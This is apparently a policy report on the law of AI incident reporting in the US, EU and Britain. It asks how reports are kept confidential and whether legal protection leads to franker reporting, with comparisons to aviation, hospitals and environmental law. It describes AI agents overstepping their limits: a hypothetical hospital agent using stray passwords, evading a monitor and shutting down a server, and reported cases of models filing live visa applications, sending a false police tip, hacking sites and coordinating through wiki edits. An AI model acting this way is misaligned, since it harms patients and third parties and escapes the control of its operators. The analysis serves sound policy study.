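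The FRONTIER Act's July text, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow secrecy for some models as well as for reports. Developers would normally publish a transparency report when they release a new model. They could postpone publication for a model supplied under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, if they sent the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce by the time they supplied the model. The postponement would last until the developer supplied the model to someone not bound by those obligations. If a developer built a model only for an intelligence agency, the public might never see a report.

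This rule does not delay incident reports. If the agent had shut down a server at a military hospital under a secret contract, the developer would still have to report it within 72 hours. But the July text has no procedure for handling classified details in incident reports, and it lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports. The Under Secretary could not lawfully send classified details to an office without cleared staff. Regulations could solve this by requiring those details to go in a separate annex that stays in Washington.

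### When California sends a report to Washington

SB 53 lets California officials send an incident report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The statute does not require them to get the developer's permission or notify it.

If California's emergency office sent the hospital report to the Commerce Department in March 2027, FOIA would apply to the department's copy. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) that the act covers documents an agency has obtained and controls, even if someone else wrote them. California's exemption would not protect that copy, so the department would have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it. Any assurance of privacy the developer received would have come from California, which might weaken the department's claim to the exemption.

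A careful official would get a written promise of confidentiality before sharing a record with another government body. The promise would also help protect the state's own copy, because a California agency generally gives up an exemption from disclosure when it releases a record to the public, but not when it gives the record to a government body that agrees to keep it confidential.

The protections in Moran's bill would still apply if the Commerce Department shared the information with another agency, such as the NSA or the FBI. However, the bill borrows a definition of "agency" that covers only federal bodies and excludes Congress, so the ten members of Congress would not be bound by the rules for agencies that receive the report. The bill authorises the department to share reports with agencies but has no provision for sending them to states, so Illinois could not count on getting the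 federal report.

California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can report under instead of following the state's own reporting rules. A developer that chooses this option must declare it to the office, and then violates state law if it fails to follow the federal standards. California could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on a company that had opted in.

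The report's protection would then depend on which standard the state had designated. Strong federal protections would cover reports that California accepted under Moran's bill. But if the state accepted reports under guidance alone, developers would give up the state's categorical exemption and might get no equivalent federal protection.

### The unpublished testing framework

Besides the classified tests, Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework under which companies may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Companies might tell officials about dangerous behaviour during the early access period, so the framework could produce something close to incident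 reports before any incident has harmed the public.

The administration finished its framework for testing AI models by the beginning of August 2026 but told the handful of companies it briefed that the framework would not be published, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or confirm who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive.

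Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued in Washington on 1 September. Later that month the government released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as revealing very little. The group then narrowed its request to four subjects:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which companies join Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, which the order also created;
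- the identity of the framework's "trusted partners";
- the legal authority for both programmes.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found on these subjects, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government claims Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for it, the last of which protects internal deliberations and privileged material. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

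The Exemption 1 claim may be sound for some passages, such as those on how the NSA measures a model's ability to attack computer systems, but it is harder to believe that all seven pages are classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that when the group sued, a White House spokesperson defended keeping some material private even if it was unclassified. Exemption 1 covers only classified material. The claim of internal deliberation also looks weak for a finished policy that officials have explained to outside companies. The judge could read the document and order the release of any part that no exemption covers.

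A good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is that companies that knew the questions could train their models to pass, and the results could show foreign governments which attacks American models make possible. A Semafor commentary argues that the framework's main value is to give the government a head start on AI's offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. But the commentary also points out that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate the models.

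Secrecy about the terms is harder to defend. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Some in the industry object that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". The government could publish the legal authority, the confidentiality rules and the names of participants without revealing any test questions.

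The terms matter to the hospital developer because it may have told the government during a review in December about the agent's use of stray passwords. Nobody outside the framework can tell whether officials promised to keep such information confidential, or whether they may pass it to an enforcement agency. An agency's agreement with a company cannot override FOIA or bind the patient, who was not a party to it.

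### The White House task force

A second federal channel began with incidents at Anthropic. In October 2026, the company disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. It also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the company had not detected this until late September (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

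President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a Defense Department undersecretary, is designing the process developers would use to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

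The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses and set up channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. The agencies recommend that developers preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and write a report afterwards.

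The hospital agent's behaviour would fit that definition, though it happened at a customer's site and not in training or evaluation. But the definition excludes events caused mainly by an adversary, for example by planting instructions for the agent to read. If the foreign group triggered the shutdown, the shutdown would not be a control incident, and perhaps only people cleared to read the threat note would have reason to suspect the group's involvement.

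California probably could not accept these practices in place of its own rules. They cover some events that SB 53 leaves out, but the theft of model weights by a person is not a case of an agent acting without instructions. Michael's process might be a better substitute once its terms are known.

In November, Michael reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. By mid-November, the administration had not announced a requirement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. No published terms explain how the government would protect the reports.

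A company that reports through Michael's process would therefore have to rely on general law. It could claim Exemption 4 against a records request, but no rule would stop the patient from using the report as evidence or restrict how officials use it. The White House task force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating AI companies. The Justice Department has its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving advanced AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, that group is also the department's main contact with the White House task force. The developer's lawyers would have to assume that a candid report could reach both the FTC and the Justice Department.

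The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 might better protect technical details of a cyberattack. But Congress last extended the act in September, and only until early December 2026, so it might have lapsed by the time of the hospital incident.

The task force has also suggested some relief from enforcement, but accounts differ. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies will report them.

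The difference matters to the hospital developer because its own agent caused the harm. The relief Geller describes would help victims of an attack, and the developer was not one. The version in Shorouk News might cover the developer if officials counted the shutdown as a cybersecurity incident. Either version is a recommendation to federal agencies and would not stop Illinois or the patient from suing.

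## Confidentiality under European Union and British law

The developer would probably give its fullest account of the hospital incident to the European Union's AI Office, which expects an analysis of the cause as well as the plain statement of what happened that California's form calls for. EU law protects that analysis mainly by binding the officials who receive it to secrecy. The law does not keep the report out of court or stop the AI Office from using it to fine the developer.

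European legislators have had less reason than Congress to bar the use of reported information as evidence, because litigants in most EU countries cannot demand the other side's files wholesale, as American litigants can in discovery.

### What the developer must report

Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists what belongs in a report under Article 55 of the AI Act. A developer that has signed this voluntary code files an initial report describing the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the developer's response. For an injury like the patient's, this report is due within 15 days. The developer updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final version within 60 days after that.

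The final version must include a root cause analysis. The hospital developer would have to describe the inputs and outputs that led to the shutdown and any safeguard that failed, including the fact that its monitor checked each account separately. It would also have to report related patterns from its monitoring of the product, including near misses. If the team had seen the agent use stray passwords in December, that would probably belong in the report. Much of what the developer hoped to confine to its privileged forensic study would then also appear in a document written for officials.

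Article 73 creates a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Their makers report to a market surveillance authority, a national product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident occurred, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). Article 73 would therefore not cover a shutdown in Chicago, but Article 55 has no such geographic limit.

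Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026 but has little to apply to yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The omnibus also sends some Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly where one company makes both the model and the system built on it.

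The guidance is also incomplete. The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The European Commission (2025) published a draft that September, which expressly excludes general-purpose models. Developers of those models have a separate reporting template, which uses the same deadlines as the code, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

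### The duty of secrecy

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the AI Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. As activemind.legal reproduces it, the article protects five interests in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective working of the act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
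- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Article 55 applies these rules to incident reports. The second paragraph of Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* also requires officials to secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it.

The EU treaties impose a similar duty on all EU officials, even after they leave their jobs, and the EU can be ordered to pay damages if they break it. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence that his employer was breaking competition law. The Commission later handed over documents that allowed the company to identify him, and Switzerland prosecuted him. In 1985 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Commission had to pay only half of his losses because he had also been careless.

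The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the AI Act's introductory text, states that confidentiality is meant to build trust between authorities. It does not mention encouraging companies to be candid. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, see a wider pattern in which smaller audiences receive sensitive information in confidence while the public gets summaries.

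The last two paragraphs of *Article 78* limit this duty. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could tell other developers about the account-linking flaw, though it does not have to. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require developers to share such lessons routinely either. Confidentiality also does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission may share confidential material with a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, so the Illinois Attorney General would need one to get the root cause analysis from the Commission.

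### A request to the Commission

The Chicago reporter could ask a colleague in Brussels to request the final report. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold, including those that companies sent them. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It would normally consult the developer, but the developer could not veto the report's release.

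The AI Act has no categorical exemption like those in the American states' laws, so the Commission would have to rely on the general exceptions to disclosure. The exception for public security, which no public interest can override, might cover a description of how to evade the developer's monitor. Two others protect commercial interests and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, but they do not apply if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". The Commission must release any part of the document that no exception covers.

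EU courts generally read the access regulation together with the confidentiality rules in other laws, without giving either automatic priority, so Article 78 alone would not decide the request.

The Commission normally has to explain how releasing a particular document would cause harm. But for some kinds of file, including state aid, merger and cartel files, the courts have accepted a general presumption of confidentiality, which lets the Commission presume harm without examining each document. A requester can try to rebut the presumption, but that is difficult without having seen the documents.

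*Commission v EnBW* (2014) would discourage an injured person from requesting a regulator's file. EnBW, a German energy company, wanted the Commission's file on a cartel that had overcharged for electrical equipment, so that it could claim damages. The Court of Justice upheld the presumption against disclosure and held that seeking compensation was not in itself an overriding public interest. EnBW would have had to show that it needed particular documents in the file.

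No EU court appears to have decided whether AI incident reports get the same treatment. If the AI Office had opened an investigation into the hospital incident, the Commission could plausibly compare its file to a cartel file. The comparison would be weaker if officials had read the report and taken no action.

Two cases about medicines point the other way. The European Medicines Agency had decided to release, with limited redactions, a clinical study of PTC Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. It had also decided to release toxicology studies of a flea and tick treatment made by an MSD company. Both companies argued that such studies should be presumed confidential, and the court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, agreed.

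In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* and *MSD Animal Health v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice rejected that argument. An authority may use a general presumption where one exists, but does not have to. A company that objects must identify particular passages and explain how releasing them would harm its commercial interests. The risk of harm must be reasonably foreseeable and not merely hypothetical.

The hospital developer could probably meet this standard for the patterns that trigger its alarms, but it would struggle to do so for the date, the injury and the fact that the agent used a stray password. In both medicines cases, however, the agency wanted to publish. The cases show that an authority can release safety data over a company's objection, which does not help a reporter much if the Commission prefers to keep the report secret.

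A reporter may have a better chance of obtaining older information. In *Baumeister* (2018), about a German financial regulator's files on a fraudulent investment firm, the Court of Justice held that a document is not confidential merely because a supervisor holds it. It also held that commercial information at least five years old has normally lost its secrecy, unless the company shows that it still matters. The case concerned financial supervision, but the same reasoning could apply to information about a monitor that the developer replaced years ago.

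If the Commission refused, the reporter could ask it to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

### What the public knows about OpenAI's reports

Nobody appears to have published a request for OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face breach, or a Commission decision on one. Public information about the notification comes mostly from press briefings. On 23 July 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the notification existed but would not discuss its contents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

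It is harder to tell what OpenAI reported about DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Independent researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made 14,666 edits to the site between May and July, using it to share results and tips with one another. When reporters asked about this in September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated that OpenAI had not reported the website incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, but this is hard to confirm because the Commission has said so little.

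The Commission can choose to disclose more. A spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident, in which researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The company said it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

The companies may have had legal grounds for not reporting some of these events. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office has demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents in cybersecurity tests. If that request leads to an investigation, the Commission will have a stronger reason to refuse public access to the file.

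### Whether a report can lead to a fine

The AI Office can use a developer's own report against it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act intentionally or negligently, and nothing in the act bars it from relying on an incident report. National market surveillance authorities can do the same with reports about high-risk systems. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, they must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, so reports are clearly meant to lead to regulatory action.

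An incident is not automatically a violation, but the hospital developer could be found to have reported late or done too little to reduce a systemic risk it knew about. The code's signatories "recognise" that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which would help the developer argue that filing a report proves nothing by itself. But this statement is in the code's introductory recitals, and it does not stop officials from using the facts in the report.

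EU law gives companies a narrow right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must hand over facts and documents even if they help prove a violation, but that the Commission cannot force it to admit the violation. On that reasoning, the AI Office could ask when the team first saw the agent use stray passwords, but could not make the developer admit negligence.

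Authorities setting a fine over an AI system must consider whether the company itself reported the violation. The act's shorter list of factors for fines on model providers does not include self-reporting, although the Commission must consider commitments made under the code.

The omnibus adds a limited restriction on the use of information. Information that the AI Office collects with its investigative powers over AI systems may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". A recital adds that information obtained under the AI Act may be used to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees, and vice versa. These limits could prevent regulators from using the same information in several unrelated cases, but they still allow fines under the AI Act. Developers submit incident reports under a different article, so the main restriction may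 not cover them.

Germany has gone further in data protection. Companies must tell regulators about breaches of personal data, but German law does not let an authority use that notification to fine the company without the company's consent. If the AI Act had a similar clause, the AI Office could still prove its case with logs and interviews.

### Aviation

EU Regulation 376/2014 already restricts the use of safety reports in civil aviation. It covers "occurrences", meaning events that endanger an aircraft or the people near it, or could if left uncorrected. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report certain occurrences within 72 hours. Governments and companies may use the information only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to attribute blame or liability.

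Governments must also not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learned of only because somebody reported them. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone manifestly and seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility. National criminal law still applies.

If the AI Act had the same rules, the AI Office could warn other hospitals about the agent and demand a better monitor, but could not use the report to fine the developer for an inadvertent mistake. The developer might lose this protection if its team had known since December that the agent would use any password it found and had sold the agent to hospitals anyway.

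Aviation is an imperfect model for AI. Many aviation reports come from individual workers who fear for their jobs, and the regulation also protects them from their employers. An AI incident report comes from a company that profits from the product, so a ban on assigning blame would shield the organisation most able to prevent future incidents.

The aviation rules also keep much more from the public than the AI Act does. RTL, a Dutch broadcaster, asked its government for information from aviation reports connected with Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that neither the public nor the media has any right of access to such information, in any form. Under the AI Act's secrecy rules, the Commission would have to justify withholding an AI incident report.

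### The report in court

Article 78 would not keep the EU report from the patient's lawyer in California. It binds those who apply the AI Act, and a company that keeps a copy of its own report is not clearly one of them. The final report could be the most useful document in the case, because it would contain the developer's own explanation of the cause.

The developer could appeal to comity, which is courts' respect for the interests of foreign governments. A federal court in northern California refused to make a company hand over its communications with the European Commission about a cartel in *In re Rubber Chemicals Antitrust Litigation* (2007), after the Commission objected. A federal court in Washington, D.C. had ordered disclosure in a similar dispute five years earlier. The argument is weaker for AI reports because the AI Act compels developers to report, whereas cartel members confess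 voluntarily and might stop if their confessions reached American plaintiffs.

A new EU directive on defective products will soon give patients injured in Europe a better way to get evidence. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The directive protects trade secrets during the case but does not exempt incident reports from disclosure.

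The AI Office might also ask for the forensic study. In competition cases, EU courts protect only communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, and in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) the Court of Justice refused to extend that protection to in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a study that an American law firm commissioned might not be privileged against the AI Office.

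### Britain

Britain has no general law that requires AI developers to report safety incidents. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, warned in 2024 that the government risked learning of new harms from the news. Parliament does not appear to have created a general reporting duty since. Narrower duties still apply, such as the requirement to report many personal data breaches within 72 hours.

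Developers can share information voluntarily with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute is not a regulator and cannot fine them. But it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers the information it holds, and anyone in the world can make a request.

Several exemptions could apply. Section 41 covers information that the government received from someone who could sue for breach of confidence if the government released it. This exemption is formally absolute, but a court would not enforce a duty of confidence if the public interest justified disclosure. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests, and officials must weigh this exemption against the public interest in disclosure. Section 23 absolutely exempts information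 that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, so it could cover a version of the threat note.

A developer that told the institute in December about its agent's use of stray passwords should therefore have obtained a written promise of confidentiality first. The promise would strengthen a claim under section 41, but it could not override the act or stop an English court from ordering the developer to disclose its own copy of the information in a lawsuit.

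## Whether protection leads to more and franker reports

Supporters of legal protection predict that developers will report sooner, and leave less out, if nobody can use their reports against them. Some good evidence for this comes from aviation, but most of it concerns pilots and air traffic controllers who feared for their own careers. The evidence about companies is weaker, and some of it suggests that companies report mainly because they expect to be caught if they don't.

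### What silence and reporting cost

The argument for protection compares two expected costs. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a developer must report an incident that few outsiders know about. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that officials find out and fine it $1 million, so silence costs $100,000 on average. If it reports, an injured person may use the report in court. Suppose this raises the chance of a $50 million judgment by one percentage point, which costs the developer $500,000 on average. A developer that cared only about money would keep quiet.

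Lawmakers could reverse this result in two ways. An evidentiary bar might cut the added chance of a judgment to a tenth of a percentage point, but not to zero, because a leaked report could still help the other side. Inspections and tips from employees might instead raise the chance of detection to 60%.

| Situation | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
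| No protection, weak enforcement | $100,000 | $500,000 | Silence |
| Evidentiary bar, weak enforcement | $100,000 | $50,000 | Reporting |
| No protection, strong enforcement | $600,000 | $500,000 | Reporting |

Protection and enforcement are therefore partial substitutes. Larger fines would also encourage reporting. With a 10% chance of detection, any fine above $5 million would make reporting cheaper than not reporting, and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would allow a fine that large after three days without a report. Actual fines would usually be far below the maximum, though.

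Enforcement is a poorer substitute for protection when the developer has decided to report and is only choosing what to leave out, because officials can notice an unreported accident more easily than a missing sentence. Suppose leaving out the engineer's remark about what the team had known since December carries a 2% chance of a $1 million fine, an expected cost of $20,000. Including it might add half a percentage point to the chance of losing $50 million, an expected cost of $250,000. The chance of a fine would have to exceed 25% before including the remark became cheaper. So protection could do more to make reports franker than to increase their number.

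A developer faces no fine for staying silent about an event that no law requires anyone to report, such as the agent's use of stray passwords in December. Protection can make reporting such an event less risky, but the developer still needs a reason to report it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests one reason for developers to report. Under its principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. Developers might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

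For a compulsory system, Kolt and colleagues recommend liability safe harbours modelled on environmental and financial regulation, combined with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting and approved auditors who could help detect it. Honest reporting would then carry less legal risk, and misreporting more. They explain why liability might discourage reporting but do not measure how much it does. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a safe harbour.

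Their proposal would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". If that protection covers only lawsuits over the filing, it would do little to reassure a developer worried about a $50 million judgment over the incident. If it also covers the incident, the patient might have no claim.

Kolt and colleagues also point out that a duty to report test results may discourage developers from testing rigorously. The hospital developer could have avoided its awkward discovery in December by not testing for problems. A safe harbour would make testing less risky for developers, but a separate duty to run certain tests might be more reliable.

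### Pilots and air traffic controllers

The most admired reporting system began after a plane crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

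The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over handling the reports the next year and now does so through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Its analysts may phone a pilot for more detail. They then remove the name and return the part of the form that identifies the sender, which the pilot keeps as proof of having reported.

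The system combines two protections. The FAA may not use a report in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

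Pilots therefore have the strongest reason to report when they suspect that a controller noticed their mistake. The waiver would be worth much less to them if there were no risk of detection.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, put the total at over two million and note that the reports have revealed hazards that other sources missed. But ASRS has always offered pilots the waiver, so the total can't show how many reports the waiver produced. Part of the growth comes from airlines' own programmes, which forward reports electronically. NASA also can't tell from the number of reports how often a problem occurs, because pilots choose what to send.

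Danish air traffic control offers a better comparison, because the rules changed abruptly. Controllers reported about 15 incidents a year when they could be punished for what they reported. In 2001, Denmark promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to those who reported within 72 hours, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and drug or alcohol abuse. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the next year.

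The increase in Danish reports was too large to be due to chance, and protection very likely contributed to it. But the same law made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for failing to report, and managers promoted the new system heavily. The Danish experience is therefore evidence for combining protection with enforcement, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

American railways tried to copy ASRS, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective, according to Wei and Heim, who suspect that AI developers may be similarly reluctant. AI companies compete fiercely over technical information, and they have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

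An ASRS for AI could still be useful if engineers, and not just their employers, could report to it. An engineer who noticed the agent using stray passwords might be more afraid of being fired than of a lawsuit against the company. The rules that protect pilots exclude accidents, so they would not have covered the injury in Chicago, but they might well have covered the December discovery.

### Hospitals

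Denmark extended a similar approach to hospitals in January 2004. Its Patient Safety Act required staff to report adverse events and barred employers, health authorities and courts from punishing them because of a report. Staff filed roughly 6,000 reports in the first year. A decade later the total was well over 100,000 a year, but by then the system also covered general practices, pharmacies and nursing homes, and patients could report too.

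Denmark had no comparable national system before 2004, so it is unclear how much of this growth came from protection. Danish patients can also get compensation without proving negligence, so a frank report threatens a Danish hospital much less than it would threaten an AI developer in an American court.

Evidence on American doctors is mostly about what they say they would do. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if reports were protected from discovery. This is a clear sign that lawsuits worry doctors, but people often overstate how much they would change their behaviour, especially when asked about a change they want.

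Fear is also only one reason for not reporting. In 2012, the federal health department's inspector general found that hospitals' own incident reporting systems had captured about 14% of the harmful events identified in Medicare patients' records. Staff had not reported most of the others because they didn't think those events had to be reported. Making reports inadmissible in court would not fix that, though clearer definitions of what to report might.

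Many hospitals have used the privilege created by the federal law on patient safety organisations. In 2019 the inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. This shows that protected reporting can attract institutions as well as individuals, but the inspector general did not compare these hospitals with others that had the same service without the privilege.

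### Companies

Medical device makers provide the strongest evidence that companies will report without much protection. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year and publishes most of them in redacted form, so injured patients' lawyers can read them. Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, but no general rule keeps manufacturers' reports out of evidence in court.

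Private litigants can't use a hospital's report of a faulty device as evidence in a civil case unless the hospital knew the report was false. Yet Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers, which are legally required to report.

This doesn't prove that the bar is useless, because manufacturers have wider duties than hospitals and receive complaints from all their customers. FDA inspectors also check their complaint files, so failing to report is risky. The number of reports is also a poor measure of their quality. Many describe an injury briefly and add that the manufacturer could not determine the cause. The calculation would predict this for companies that must report but have little reason to be frank.

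Researchers have more to compare in environmental law, because states made different choices. During the 1990s, about half of them passed laws that made companies' environmental self-audits privileged, reduced penalties for violations that companies disclosed, or both. In 1998, the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers in states with and without such laws and found no evidence that the laws had increased audits or disclosures.

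Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached a more favourable conclusion in *Coerced Confessions* (2008). They studied which facilities disclosed violations under the Environmental Protection Agency's policy of reducing penalties for those that did. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had immunity for self-disclosed violations, and also if they had recently been inspected or faced another enforcement measure. Immunity and inspections weren't assigned at random, so other differences between facilities may explain some of the result. Still, the study used companies' actual decisions, and both findings fit the calculation.

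Companies mostly disclosed minor violations, however, such as failures to keep records or file paperwork. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, found this by comparing disclosed violations with those the agency had detected itself. An AI safe harbour could have the same result. A developer might promptly report a dozen harmless errors but withhold the one that could lose it a lawsuit, and a regulator that judged the policy by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

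Companies' use of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has been disappointing despite its broad protections. By mid-2018, only six companies and other non-federal organisations were contributing threat information to the government's automated sharing system, while about 190 were receiving it, according to the news site Nextgov. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general later found that participation fell from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the amount of information shared fell by 93%.

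The act's protections did not change during those two years, so they can't explain the fall. The inspector general attributed much of it to a large contributor that stopped sharing because of security concerns, and also criticised the department's efforts to recruit participants. The audits did not count threat information that companies shared through private groups. Protection alone isn't enough to sustain a reporting system, but companies might have shared less without it.

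Compulsory reporting can have benefits even if it doesn't make companies frank. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

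### Learning and punishment in one system

The American examples above come from industries that Wei and Heim compared. They reviewed nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified reporting systems by seven features, including who reports, whether the law requires it and who learns the reporter's identity.

Wei and Heim found few systems designed both to learn from failures and to punish them, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. Regulators tend to run compulsory systems for serious harm, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run non-punitive ones, which often cover near misses. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need several AI reporting systems instead of one. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) also favour combining compulsory,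 voluntary and public reporting.

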